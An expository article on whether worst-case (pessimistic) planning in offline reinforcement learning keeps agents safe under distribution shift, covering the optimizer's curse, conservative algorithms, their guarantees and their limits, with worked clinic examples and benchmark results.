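# Does Planning for the Worst Case Keep Learning Agents Safe in Unfamiliar Situations?

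## Learning agents, unfamiliar situations and planning for the worst case

An agent that plans for the worst case keeps a set of models of its environment, all consistent with what it has observed so far, and rates each course of action by its result under the least favourable model. Machine learning researchers use this method mainly to get dependable behaviour from limited data. It has also drawn interest in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, because such an agent tends to stick to actions whose results it knows well, and a bad guess about an unfamiliar action can be disastrous. How reliable that tendency is depends on details of the method, which come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with agents that learn from rewards.

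### States, actions and data

A reinforcement learning agent works in steps. At each step it observes a *state*, selects an *action*, receives a number called the *reward* and passes to a new state. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, takes as examples a robot's sensor readings, with motor commands as the actions, and a patient's vital signs, with treatments as the actions. A *policy* is a rule for selecting an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. The *dynamics* of the environment fix the probability of each next state, given the present state and action; dynamics and rewards together make up a *model*. To compare policies, one adds up the rewards that each would collect on average:

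$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The quantity $J(\pi)$ is the *expected return* of the policy $\pi$. It measures only what the designers chose to reward, which may not be everything they care about.

The agent does not initially know the dynamics. It must estimate what would happen under policies that nobody has run, using a *dataset* of past records. Each record contains a state, an action, the reward and the next state. In *offline reinforcement learning*, the dataset is fixed and the agent cannot interact further with the environment during training. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, Jiang and Xie (2025) motivate this restriction with the examples of patients, users and students, because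 good simulators of people are hard to build and an agent that experiments on real people can hurt them while it is still learning.

The situations and actions in the data, with their frequencies, form the *training distribution*. Its *support* is the set of state-action pairs that can appear in the data, however rarely. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the situations an agent meets in use and those in the training distribution. A program that sorts photographs can often ignore it, since tomorrow's photographs resemble today's. An agent cannot count on this resemblance. Its training states come from whatever policy collected the data, as *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023) explains, whereas the states it later meets come from running its own policy. An agent that learns to act differently from the old policy therefore shifts the distribution itself, which is called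 *agent-induced shift*. *Exogenous shift* happens whatever the agent does, as when a new disease reaches a hospital.

Jiang and Xie give a simple bound on how much distribution shift can increase prediction error. If a policy visits each state-action pair at most $C$ times as often as it appears in the dataset, the average prediction error under that policy is at most $C$ times the average error on the data. With $C=10$, an error of 0.01 on the data can rise to at most 0.1 in use, which may be tolerable. But if the policy visits even one pair outside the data's support, $C$ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

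### Why a maximiser picks out its own errors

The obvious way to use a dataset, estimating the value of every available action and taking the one with the highest estimate, systematically overestimates the value of the chosen action. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that the chosen option should be expected to fall short of its estimate even when every estimate is unbiased, that is, correct on average.

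To prove this, let $b$ be the option that is truly best and $c$ the one with the highest estimate. The estimate of $c$ is never below the estimate of $b$, so on average it is at least as high. The estimate of $b$ on average equals the true value of $b$, which is at least the true value of $c$. The estimate of $c$ is therefore, on average, at least as high as its true value, and the two averages are equal only if noise never changes the choice. Selection alone produces this bias, even when the estimates are made carefully.

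When three options are all worth zero and their estimates are independent with a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate averages 0.85. Real differences between the options reduce this overestimate, though less than the original 2006 paper suggested. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports an average disappointment of 0.54 when the true values are one unit apart, instead of the 0.22 printed in 2006. In that setting, the highest estimate identifies the right option 73% of the time.

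The problem is worse when an agent knows the values of some actions more accurately than others. Suppose it knows almost exactly that one action is worth 0.6, and also has twenty other actions, each truly worth 0.4, with estimates that carry independent normal noise of standard deviation 0.2. The highest of the twenty estimates averages about 0.77, and an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate misses the best action about 97 times in 100. Jiang and Xie describe the same failure in a *bandit*, a problem with a single state, where an action with very few samples can win by random fluctuation even though abundant data support a better one. High overall accuracy does not solve the problem, because a search over policies tends to favour those whose value the model overestimates. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that optimisation can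 systematically exploit a model's errors even when the model fits its training data very well.

In problems with many steps, the agent takes the maximum repeatedly, because the value of an action today includes the value of the best-looking action tomorrow. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial by Levine and colleagues, explains that if the learned values are too high for an unfamiliar action, and the policy can produce that action, training will teach it to do so. An agent that learns by interaction tries the action, gets a poor result and revises the estimate, but an offline agent can't do this before deployment. If the action cannot be undone, either kind of agent will cause the harm before it can correct its estimate.

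### Rating a policy by its worst model

A pessimistic agent plans for the worst case over a set of models, called its *uncertainty set* $\mathcal{M}$, instead of relying on a single best guess. In one construction that Jiang and Xie describe, the designer starts from a class of candidate dynamics, scores each candidate by how probable it makes the recorded transitions, and keeps all those that score nearly as well as the best. Where data are plentiful, the remaining models must roughly agree, because a model that differed much from the others would have scored poorly. Outside the data's support, the recorded transitions don't constrain the models, so the remaining ones can differ as widely as the original candidates did. Their disagreement reflects *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from a lack of data and which more data would reduce.

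The *maximin* policy is the one whose lowest expected return over the set is highest:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{M\in\mathcal{M}} J_M(\pi)$$

where $J_M(\pi)$ is the expected return of $\pi$ if $M$ is the true model. The order of operations matters. Each policy faces the model that is worst for it in particular, and only then does the agent compare policies. Many offline algorithms get a similar effect by subtracting an *uncertainty penalty*, an amount that grows with epistemic uncertainty, from estimated rewards or values. The word *pessimism* covers both methods.

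If the true model $M^*$ belongs to the set, a guarantee follows at once. For every policy $\pi$,

$$J_{M^*}(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \min_{M\in\mathcal{M}} J_M(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \min_{M\in\mathcal{M}} J_M(\pi)$$

The first inequality holds because $M^*$ is one of the models over which the minimum is taken, and the second holds because $\hat\pi$ maximises that minimum. The agent's actual return is therefore at least the best worst-case return available.

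Suppose a clinic's agent must choose between two treatments, with a recovery score between 0 and 1 as the reward. Based on thousands of records, the expected reward of the usual treatment is between 0.55 and 0.65. A new treatment appears in only a handful of records. Its expected reward is estimated at 0.7, but models that fit the data give values from 0.1 to 0.95. A maximiser compares 0.7 with about 0.6 and prescribes the new treatment. A pessimist compares 0.1 with 0.55 and prescribes the usual one. The pessimist ignores the upper ends of both ranges, but it would switch to the new treatment if the lower end of that treatment's range rose to 0.56.

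This caution can make an agent miss the best action, but Jiang and Xie bound the resulting loss. Choosing the action with the highest lower bound loses at most the difference between the best action's true value and its lower bound. Uncertainty about the other actions, however large, does not increase this limit. The limit is small when the data cover the best action well, but it guarantees almost nothing when nobody has tried that action. If the new treatment's true value is 0.95, the bound allows a loss of 0.85, and the actual loss is between 0.3 and 0.4.

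An agent that minds such losses can use *minimax regret* instead, which picks the policy whose largest shortfall from the best available policy is smallest:

$$\arg\min_{\pi}\ \max_{M\in\mathcal{M}}\left[J_M(\pi^*_M)-J_M(\pi)\right]$$

where $\pi^*_M$ is the best policy if $M$ is true. Let the two treatments' values vary independently within their ranges. The usual treatment then has a largest regret of 0.95 − 0.55 = 0.40, and the new one 0.65 − 0.10 = 0.55, so an agent that must commit to one treatment again takes the usual one. Randomising changes the answer. Prescribing the new treatment with probability 0.42 brings the largest expected regret down to about 0.23, so the regret-minimiser experiments on roughly two patients in five. The maximin agent never does, since any chance of the new treatment lowers its worst case below 0.55. For someone hoping that pessimism will keep an agent near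 what it knows, the two rules are therefore far from interchangeable, even though both look at worst cases.

### Caution about odds and caution about models

Economists arrived at maximin by studying human preferences. Daniel Ellsberg made famous an example with two urns. The first holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whether red or black wins, although no single probability of drawing red from the second urn could justify both preferences. This preference for known probabilities over unknown ones is called *ambiguity aversion*, and it is the attitude behind maximin. *Risk aversion* is a dislike of spread in the outcomes when the probabilities are known, as when someone takes a certain 45 dollars over a fair coin toss that pays 100 dollars or nothing.

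Maximin is the strictest form of ambiguity aversion. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms behaves as if they held a set of probability distributions and rated each option by its lowest expected utility across the set. One axiom expresses a taste for hedging, requiring that a person indifferent between two options like a mixture of them at least as much as either. Someone indifferent between red and black in the second urn should be glad to let a fair coin pick the colour, because the coin makes the chance of winning one half whatever the urn holds. The theorem is limited as a defence of maximin for machines because it derives the set from the person's preferences, and the set need not contain the true distribution.

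An agent can be averse to ambiguity without being averse to risk. The maximin agent still averages over outcomes within each model. Suppose the clinic's agent could also choose a third treatment which, on overwhelming evidence, gives 99 patients in 100 a score of 0.7 and kills the hundredth, for a score of 0. Its expected reward is 0.693, with hardly any uncertainty, so the agent prefers it to the usual treatment's 0.55. Designers who object can give death a much lower score, since taking the minimum over models does not make the agent more averse to a known risk of death.

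### The safety argument as four conditions

The hope that pessimism prevents catastrophic errors of extrapolation rests on four conditions:

1. The uncertainty set contains the models that matter: the true one, or at least one that predicts each catastrophe the agent could cause.
2. Unfamiliar actions get low worst-case values, lower than those of some familiar alternative.
3. The agent can choose to remain in familiar situations.
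4. Familiar situations are safe.

The first condition is meant to ensure that low values correspond to real danger. The second and third keep the agent in familiar situations, and the fourth makes those situations harmless. Each condition can fail while the other three hold, and all four failures could happen in the clinic.

Suppose no model in the set allows for a lethal interaction between the new treatment and a common drug. The agent avoids the treatment at first, but only because some models still predict that it does little good, which keeps its worst case at 0.1. Then a trial on patients who do not take the drug shows that the treatment works. This rules out the models that predicted little benefit, the worst case rises to 0.6, and the agent prescribes the treatment to everyone, including patients who take the drug. Steier distinguishes this failure, misspecification, from poor coverage,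 which makes a pessimistic agent too cautious. Pessimism does not protect against misspecification, because the error does not appear as uncertainty and so is not penalized.

The second condition can fail even when the set contains the true model. If the set is wide enough to include a model in which the usual treatment has stopped working and scores 0.05, the new treatment has the better worst case, at 0.1. The pessimist then abandons the treatment it understands best. The guarantee still holds, but only for a score of at least 0.1.

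The third case is a disease that appears nowhere in the records. Every option, including no treatment, is then outside the support. The agent can rank these options by their worst cases, but none of them returns it to a familiar situation.

The last failure occurs in familiar situations. The usual treatment may score well on recovery after thirty days while slowly causing kidney damage that nobody recorded. Because data on the treatment are plentiful and the models' predictions are similar, the pessimistic agent prescribes it, and the choice looks cautious. More records of the same kind would only narrow the range around 0.6.

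## How offline learning algorithms penalise the unfamiliar

Of the conditions for safety, algorithm designers have worked most on the one that requires low values for unfamiliar actions. Most of their methods descend from algorithms published between 2019 and 2022, and nearly all of these repair the same step of learning. An algorithm learns the *value* $Q(s,a)$ of an action, the expected return from taking $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards, by moving its estimate towards a target:

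$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

The dataset supplies the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$, but it may not contain the action $a'$ that looks best in $s'$, so the target may include a value that no record supports. In *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026) describe how an inflated value for $a'$ raises the estimate for $(s,a)$, which in turn raises the estimates for the states leading to $s$.

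### Keeping the policy near recorded behaviour

Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), introduced in 2019, restricts the choice of $a'$. It first trains a generative model to imitate the actions recorded in each state. It then draws candidate actions from that model, adjusts them slightly and takes the maximum estimated value over these candidates only. The resulting policy picks the highest-valued action among those that the data-collecting policy might plausibly have taken.

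TD3+BC, from 2021, does without the generative model. It takes an existing algorithm, TD3, and adds an imitation term, so that training maximises the following quantity, averaged over the recorded pairs $(s,a)$:

$$\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s))-\left(\pi(s)-a\right)^2$$

The first part draws the policy towards actions with high estimated values, and the second draws it back towards the recorded action. Suppose the action is a drug dose, the recorded dose is 10 units, and the estimated value rises by $k$ for every extra unit. The maximum is then at a dose of $10+\lambda k/2$ units. If $\lambda=2$ and $k=1$, the policy prescribes 11 units, even if a higher dose is harmful. The imitation term limits how far an error in the estimated values can move the policy without correcting the error itself.

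Both algorithms measure distance from what people did, which is a rough substitute for what the data reveal. Zhang and colleagues object that such a strict constraint can keep the learner from the best policy. The constraint also gives little guidance in unfamiliar states. In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) count an action as familiar in a state if its frequency there exceeds a small threshold. By that definition, a state absent from the data has no familiar actions, so the policy has nothing to stay near.

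### Lowering the values of absent actions

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, from 2020, leaves the policy free and changes the values. It adds this term to the error that training minimises:

$$\alpha\left(\log\sum_{a}e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal D}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\right)$$

The highest values in the state dominate the logarithm, so minimising it pushes them down. The second part pushes the values of recorded actions back up. Suppose a policy picks actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. The net downward push on an action's value is proportional to that probability minus the action's share of the records, so an action with probability 0.5 and a share of 0.01 is pushed down strongly.

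Conservative Q-learning (CQL) always lowers its value estimate for an action that nobody has taken. It does the same for a rare action that looks good, even if there are enough data to estimate its value well. An action that makes up one per cent of a million records has 10,000 recorded outcomes, which leave little epistemic uncertainty, but CQL still penalises it because the penalty depends on the action's share of the records.

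CQL must also sample unseen actions at every training step in order to push them down, which makes it slow, as Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, points out. Implicit Q-learning, or IQL, from 2021, never evaluates an unseen action. It fits a state value $V(s)$ to the values of recorded actions by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\left[\,\left|\tau-\mathbf 1\{Q(s,a)<V(s)\}\right|\left(Q(s,a)-V(s)\right)^2\right]$$

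and then uses $r+\gamma V(s')$ as the target. Errors where the action is better than $V(s)$ get weight $\tau$, and the others get $1-\tau$. If a state's records contain two equally common actions, worth 0 and 1, then $\tau=0.5$ gives $V=0.5$, the average, and $\tau=0.9$ gives $V=0.9$. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the value of the best recorded action. The final policy imitates the recorded actions, with more weight on those that beat $V$.

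IQL has no way to recognise sparse data, so Wanjari's variant, Geo-IQL, adds one. It computes each record's average distance to its ten nearest neighbours in the dataset. It leaves rewards unchanged for the most closely packed 30% of records and lowers the rest by an amount that grows with the distance.

Another way to lower values is to train several estimates and subtract their disagreement. Zhang and colleagues use two, with the lower bound

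$$\frac{Q_1+Q_2}{2}-\beta\,\frac{|Q_1-Q_2|}{2}$$

With $\beta=1$, the setting used in every environment, the formula equals the smaller of the two estimates, so applying this uncertainty penalty is the same as taking the minimum over a set with two members.

### Penalising imagined experience

The remaining algorithms learn a dynamics model, use it to simulate experience, and train the policy on a mixture of real and simulated steps. The policy can then practise in situations that the dataset lacks, but it can also learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

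MOPO, from 2020, trains an *ensemble*, several models fitted separately to the same data, and replaces each predicted reward $\hat r$ with

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where $u$ measures uncertainty. People often describe $u$ as the disagreement among the models. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, instead class MOPO's penalty as *aleatoric*, meaning that it reflects the randomness the models predict in the outcome. The two can come apart. After a million recorded coin tosses, the models agree almost perfectly about the coin and still predict a random result. A penalty on predicted randomness makes the agent avoid a gamble it understands, which is closer to risk aversion than to pessimism about models.

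Disagreement between models can still show where data is missing. Ni and colleagues trained an ensemble on records from a two-action bandit in which only one action had been taken. The models' disagreement about the reward was roughly ten times as large for the untried action as for the recorded one. Later algorithms keep MOPO's formula but replace $u$. MOBILE (2023) uses inconsistencies between the value updates that different models imply, and SUMO (2025) uses distances to the nearest recorded points.

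MOReL, also from 2020, applies a penalty only when the models disagree about a state-action pair by more than a threshold. The imagined episode then moves to an absorbing state, which it can never leave, and the agent receives a large negative reward. A MOPO agent will enter an uncertain region if the predicted gain exceeds the penalty, for example if the gain is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.3. MOReL makes that choice unattractive when the disagreement is above the threshold.

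The difference also affects how many steps ahead the algorithms can simulate. MOPO continues to rely on estimated values in uncertain regions, and Ni and colleagues report that it typically simulates only one to five steps. MOReL ends a simulation when it enters such a region, and can simulate up to 500 steps.

RAMBO (2022) trains a policy without a separate measure of uncertainty. It alternates between improving the policy against the current dynamics model and altering the model to reduce the policy's value, while requiring the model to keep fitting the recorded transitions. These transitions constrain the model where they are plentiful, but elsewhere its predictions can become as unfavourable to the policy as the training procedure allows. The policy therefore adapts to a model that is pessimistic where data is scarce.

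### The models each algorithm guards against

Several of these algorithms never mention a set of models, but their updates give the same result as planning for the worst case over one. Ni and colleagues derive the sets. For BCQ, IQL and related algorithms, in the idealised form where the maximum runs over recorded actions, every model in the set matches the observed frequencies exactly on recorded pairs. Every other action leads to an artificial absorbing state, with rewards anywhere between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$. In the worst case the agent then receives $-r_{\max}$ forever, which makes the value of an unrecorded action

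$$-\frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

With $r_{\max}=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, that is −100, the lowest return possible.

The real environment is usually not in this set, because untried actions do not all lead to the same dead end. The worst case is still a valid lower bound if the observed frequencies are correct, since no consequence of an untried action can score below the minimum. Such an agent assigns an untried action the worst possible value without needing a model of how that action would cause a catastrophe.

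The weakness is that the set leaves no room for error in the recorded pairs. Suppose the clinic has 2,500 records of the usual treatment, with an average score of 0.6, and 17 of the new one, with an average of 0.7. Both treatments appear in the data, so the idealised algorithm treats both averages as exact and prescribes the new treatment. Practical versions reduce this problem. BCQ proposes rare actions less often, and IQL with $\tau$ below 1 gives them little weight, but neither calculates how far an average of 17 scores could be from the treatment's true average.

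RAMBO's set contains every model whose average departure from the observed frequencies stays within a budget:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\left[\operatorname{div}\left(m(s,a),m_{\mathcal D}(s,a)\right)\right]\le\epsilon$$

Here $m_{\mathcal D}$ is the model that reproduces the observed frequencies, and $\operatorname{div}$ measures the difference between two distributions. One choice is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same event and never exceeds 1.

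If the budget is 0.01, the set includes a model in which the new treatment always scores 0, because that treatment makes up less than 1% of the clinic's records. Changing the usual treatment's score uses up the budget much faster, because almost all the records concern it, so its worst case only falls from 0.60 to 0.59. The agent therefore prescribes the usual treatment. This comparison depends on the new treatment's share of the data, so even with ten times as many records of each treatment, the set would still allow a score of 0 unless the designer also reduced the budget.

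The correspondence for MOPO is looser. Ni and colleagues place it and MOReL in a *soft* version of worst-case planning, where the adversary may choose any distribution over next states but pays for each departure from the true dynamics. They measure departures by *KL divergence*, which expresses how far one probability distribution is from another and is infinite when the first allows something that the second rules out. If the price per unit of divergence is $\alpha$, the worst case is approximately

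$$\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right]-\frac{1}{2\alpha}\operatorname{Var}\left[V(s')\right]$$

so the adversary's effect is roughly a penalty on the variance of the next state's value. A low price permits larger departures and makes the penalty heavier.

In practice nobody knows the true dynamics, so the ensemble is used in their place. Its variance combines the randomness of outcomes with disagreement among the models. The substitution also affects safety, because the worst case cannot include an outcome to which the ensemble gives zero probability, at any finite penalty. MOReL's absorbing state resembles the BCQ set more closely, but disagreement among the models, rather than absence from the data, determines the boundary.

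Ni and colleagues do not derive such a set for TD3+BC or CQL. Both algorithms discourage an action more strongly the more unusual it is compared with the recorded behaviour, and the strength of this penalty does not depend on which models fit the data.

### A penalty that shrinks with the number of records

The theory has a cleaner algorithm, *pessimistic value iteration*, which Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, introduced. It suits problems with a fixed number of steps $H$ and rewards between 0 and 1. Starting from the last step and working backwards, it computes

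$$\hat Q_h(s,a)=\max\left\{0,\ \hat r_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,\hat V_{h+1}(s')-\Gamma_h(s,a)\right\}$$

In this formula $\hat r_h$ and $\hat P_h$ are the average reward and the transition frequencies in the data, and $\hat V_{h+1}(s')$ is the highest value available at the next step. When there are few enough states to count visits, a standard penalty is

$$\Gamma_h(s,a)=\frac{cH}{\sqrt{n_h(s,a)}}$$

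where $n_h(s,a)$ is the number of times the pair appears at step $h$, and $c$ depends on the desired confidence and, logarithmically, on the size of the problem. A pair that never appears gets a value of 0, the lowest possible. The policy then takes the action with the highest $\hat Q_h$.

The penalty includes a square root because the error of an average falls with the square root of the number of observations, so halving the penalty takes four times as many records. In the clinic's one-step problem, setting $c=2.5$ gives penalties of 0.05 for the usual treatment and 0.61 for the new one, which leaves values of 0.55 and 0.09. If the new treatment kept its average of 0.7, it would overtake the usual one at 278 records.

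Algorithms that learn by interaction often add a bonus of the same form to encourage exploration. Jin and colleagues note that pessimistic value iteration subtracts it instead.

A penalty proportional to $H$ assumes the outcome could vary over the whole possible range. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls this overly pessimistic and describes a refinement that replaces $H$ with the estimated standard deviation of the sum of the reward and the next state's value. If a problem has 100 steps and that standard deviation is 5, the main part of the penalty is 20 times smaller. Shrinking the original penalty to the same size would take 400 times as many records.

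### Coverage of a single good policy

Jin and colleagues prove that the return lost by this algorithm depends on the data for a good policy, and not on how well the data cover every alternative. Their proof begins with the error

$$\iota_h(s,a)=\text{correct one-step target}-\hat Q_h(s,a)$$

where the correct target uses the true rewards and transitions but keeps the algorithm's own estimate of future value. For a policy that always takes the action with the highest $\hat Q_h$, they show that

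$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ -\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\left[\iota_h\right]+\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\iota_h\right]$$

where $J$ is now the undiscounted return over $H$ steps. The first sum follows the learned policy $\hat\pi$, and it is the dangerous one. Without a penalty, it contains the optimizer's curse, since $\iota_h$ is negative wherever the algorithm overestimates a value. Jin and colleagues call the resulting loss *spurious correlation*.

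Now suppose that $\Gamma_h$ is at least as large as the estimation error at every pair. Subtracting it makes every $\iota_h$ non-negative and at most $2\Gamma_h$. The first sum can then no longer add to the loss, which leaves

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ 2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\right]$$

The right-hand side includes only penalties along the path of the best policy $\pi^*$, so the limit on the loss from a single choice extends to problems with many steps.

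The proof holds however the data collector chose actions, even adversarially, but only if the data come from the environment in which the policy will run. For environments that are linear in known features, Jin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this result by more than a factor that depends on the number of features and steps.

Jiang and Xie put the same contrast into one formula. For a comparison policy $\pi_{\mathrm{cp}}$, the lost return is, up to a constant factor, at most

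$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log\left(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta\right)}{n}}$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, $n$ is the number of records, $\mathcal F$ and $\Pi$ are the sets of candidate value functions and policies, and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. For an algorithm that simply picks the policy with the highest estimate, $C$ is the worst ratio between a policy's visits and the data's, over all candidate policies. For a pessimistic algorithm, it is the ratio for $\pi_{\mathrm{cp}}$ alone.

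The difference can be large. Suppose an agent makes 20 successive choices between two options, and each sequence of choices leads to a different final state. There are about a million sequences, so in any dataset at least one accounts for no more than about a millionth of the records, and $C$ is at least a million for the ordinary algorithm. If half the records follow one good sequence, a pessimistic algorithm can compete with that sequence at $C=2$. The ordinary algorithm then needs roughly half a million times as much data for the same bound.

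The bound holds against any policy that the data cover, even when they do not cover the best one. The result is therefore useful with imperfect data, but the guaranteed performance is only as good as the behaviour in the records.

Whether the data cover an action depends on how the designer describes the situation. Jiang and Xie observe that when values are linear in a set of features, the data only need to cover the relevant combinations of features, and the guarantee can hold even for state-action pairs that never occur in the data. Suppose a clinic has $n$ records of patients on drug A alone, $n$ on drug B alone, and none of patients on both, and assumes that the drugs' effects add up. In the linear version of the algorithm, the penalty for the combination is only about 1.4 times the penalty for either drug on its own, because the data give good estimates of both effects. If the drugs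 interact lethally, the agent has given a small penalty to a lethal treatment.

### Scores on simulated robots

Most comparisons use D4RL, a collection of datasets in which the main tasks are to make simulated robots run, hop or walk. Random behaviour scores 0 and an expert policy scores 100. Ni and colleagues list results on 12 of its datasets, which combine three robots with four qualities of data. The averages are:

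| Algorithm | Year | Where the caution enters | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 2020 | Values of unrecorded actions | 61.6 |
| RAMBO | 2022 | Adversarial dynamics model | 68.9 |
| MOPO | 2020 | Predicted rewards | 70.3 |
| MOBILE | 2023 | Predicted rewards | 80.0 |
| SUMO | 2025 | Predicted rewards | 81.5 |
| VIPO | 2025 | Predicted rewards, with a model also trained for consistent values | 83.6 |

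The averages leave out large reversals between individual datasets. With mediocre data for the hopping robot, RAMBO scores 96.6 and MOPO 62.8. With a mixture of mediocre and expert data for the walking robot, MOPO scores 112.9 and RAMBO 68.3. Neither MOPO's fixed penalty nor RAMBO's adversarial model is clearly better. NEUBAY, a penalty-free algorithm that Ni and colleagues propose in the same paper, averages 80.1.

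Data quality matters more than the choice of algorithm. The best and worst algorithms in the table are 22 points apart, whereas VIPO's average score varies by 82 points across datasets, from 32 on data from random behaviour to 114 on mixtures of mediocre and expert data. The theory predicts this, since data from random behaviour rarely covers what a good policy would do.

The published scores are less reliable evidence about deployment. Ni and colleagues report that researchers commonly choose an offline algorithm's settings by running the trained policies in the real test environment, and that this is true of both their own work and the work they compare it with. For most model-based methods, those settings include the strength of the penalty. A hospital with a fixed dataset cannot try several penalty strengths on patients and keep the best. The scores therefore show what a well-chosen penalty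 can achieve, and a designer choosing it from the data alone may do considerably worse.

Variation between training runs is another reason for doubt. Wanjari trained CQL and IQL five times each on a mixed-quality dataset for the hopping robot. CQL averaged 82.6, close to the 86.3 that Ni and colleagues list, but with a standard deviation of 21.1. IQL averaged 80.1 with a standard deviation of 21.8, so five runs are too few to tell which is better. Geo-IQL averaged 98.9, but its 19-point lead over IQL has a standard error of about 10 points. The newer algorithms seem steadier. VIPO's reported standard deviation is below 2 points on all 12 datasets. That steadiness may matter more for safety than the average does, because an operator deploys a single trained policy.

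### A bound on lost return is not a bound on harm

The theorems limit how much expected return the agent gives up compared with some other policy, but not the probability of any particular event. Suppose the clinic's learned policy is guaranteed to lose at most 0.02. A death scores 0, which is 0.6 less than an average recovery, so the guarantee allows one additional death for every 30 patients.

The designers could score a death at −100. A loss of 0.02 would then allow only one additional death in about 5,000 patients, but the scores would span 101 units instead of 1. A penalty proportional to that range would be 101 times larger, and bringing the guarantee back to 0.02 would take about 10,000 times as many records. The penalty based on standard deviation can reduce the number of records needed when deaths are rare, but it relies on an estimate of the spread that is poor until the data contain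 some deaths.

In medicine, too, a high return does not rule out harm. Wanjari also trained Geo-IQL on hospital records of patients with sepsis, to choose among 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. He could not test the policy on patients, so he compared its choices with their clinicians' instead of measuring survival. In the last steps of treatment, it agreed with the clinicians 86% of the time, against 75% for IQL. Over the whole treatment, it agreed with them less often than IQL did, 64% against 69%, and its vasopressor doses were further from theirs. By its own learned values, it was slightly better than the clinicians, but overestimation distorts those values.

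The guarantees also cover little of what happens after an agent has left the recorded situations. In their paper on adaptive priors, Ni and colleagues argue that small errors can carry a policy into states that are rare or absent in the data, and that conservative training seldom prepares it for them. A penalty can steer the agent away from such a state, but once the agent is there, every available action may carry the same large penalty, so that the values give no information about how to get back.

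Steier recommends checking how well the data cover a new policy before deploying it. If coverage is poor, he advises reporting a range for the policy's return and leaving it unused until more data arrive. Part of the caution then comes from people who can refuse to run the agent. But the check cannot detect a harm that the records omit, such as the kidney damage at the clinic.

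## When staying close to the data makes an agent safe

We can infer little about harm from a bound on lost return, but pessimism also tends to keep an agent to behaviour its data covers. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) showed that this tendency can be strong enough to produce good and safe behaviour even when every reward in the dataset is wrong.

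### Training on the wrong rewards

Li and colleagues took standard datasets and replaced the rewards with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true reward multiplied by −1. They trained five offline algorithms on each version. Two of them, ATAC and PSPI, are provably pessimistic because they train the policy against the least favourable value function that still fits the data. The others were CQL, IQL and the decision transformer, which predicts the next action from recent history and a target return and has no pessimistic component. For comparison, they trained policies only to imitate the recorded actions.

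The D4RL tests used the hopping, walking and running robots. The hopping robot earns a point for every step it stays upright, plus more for moving forward, and an episode ends when it falls or after 1,000 steps. The negated reward therefore charges a point for every step upright, which favours falling early. ATAC nevertheless obtained these scores, measured by the true reward:

| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | Imitation | ATAC, true reward | ATAC, zeros | ATAC, random | ATAC, negated |
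|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping, random behaviour | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopping, mediocre policy | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopping, many policies | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Hopping, expert | 108.5 | 110.6 | 111.1 | 110.9 | 110.7 | 110.9 |
| Walking, mediocre policy | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Running, mediocre and expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

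In the mediocre data, the hopping robot falls after 457 steps on average. Imitation kept it upright for 541 steps and ATAC with the true reward for 808, but ATAC with each of the wrong rewards kept it upright for more than 997. In the data from random behaviour, the robot falls after 22 steps, but ATAC trained on the negated reward kept it upright for 959.

Staying upright is only part of the task. On the data from many policies, PSPI trained on the negated reward stayed up for all 1,000 steps but scored 31, against 101 with the true reward, so it must have moved forward much less. The running robot gets no such help from its data, because its episodes all last 1,000 steps however badly it runs. With wrong rewards, ATAC did worse than imitation on this robot.

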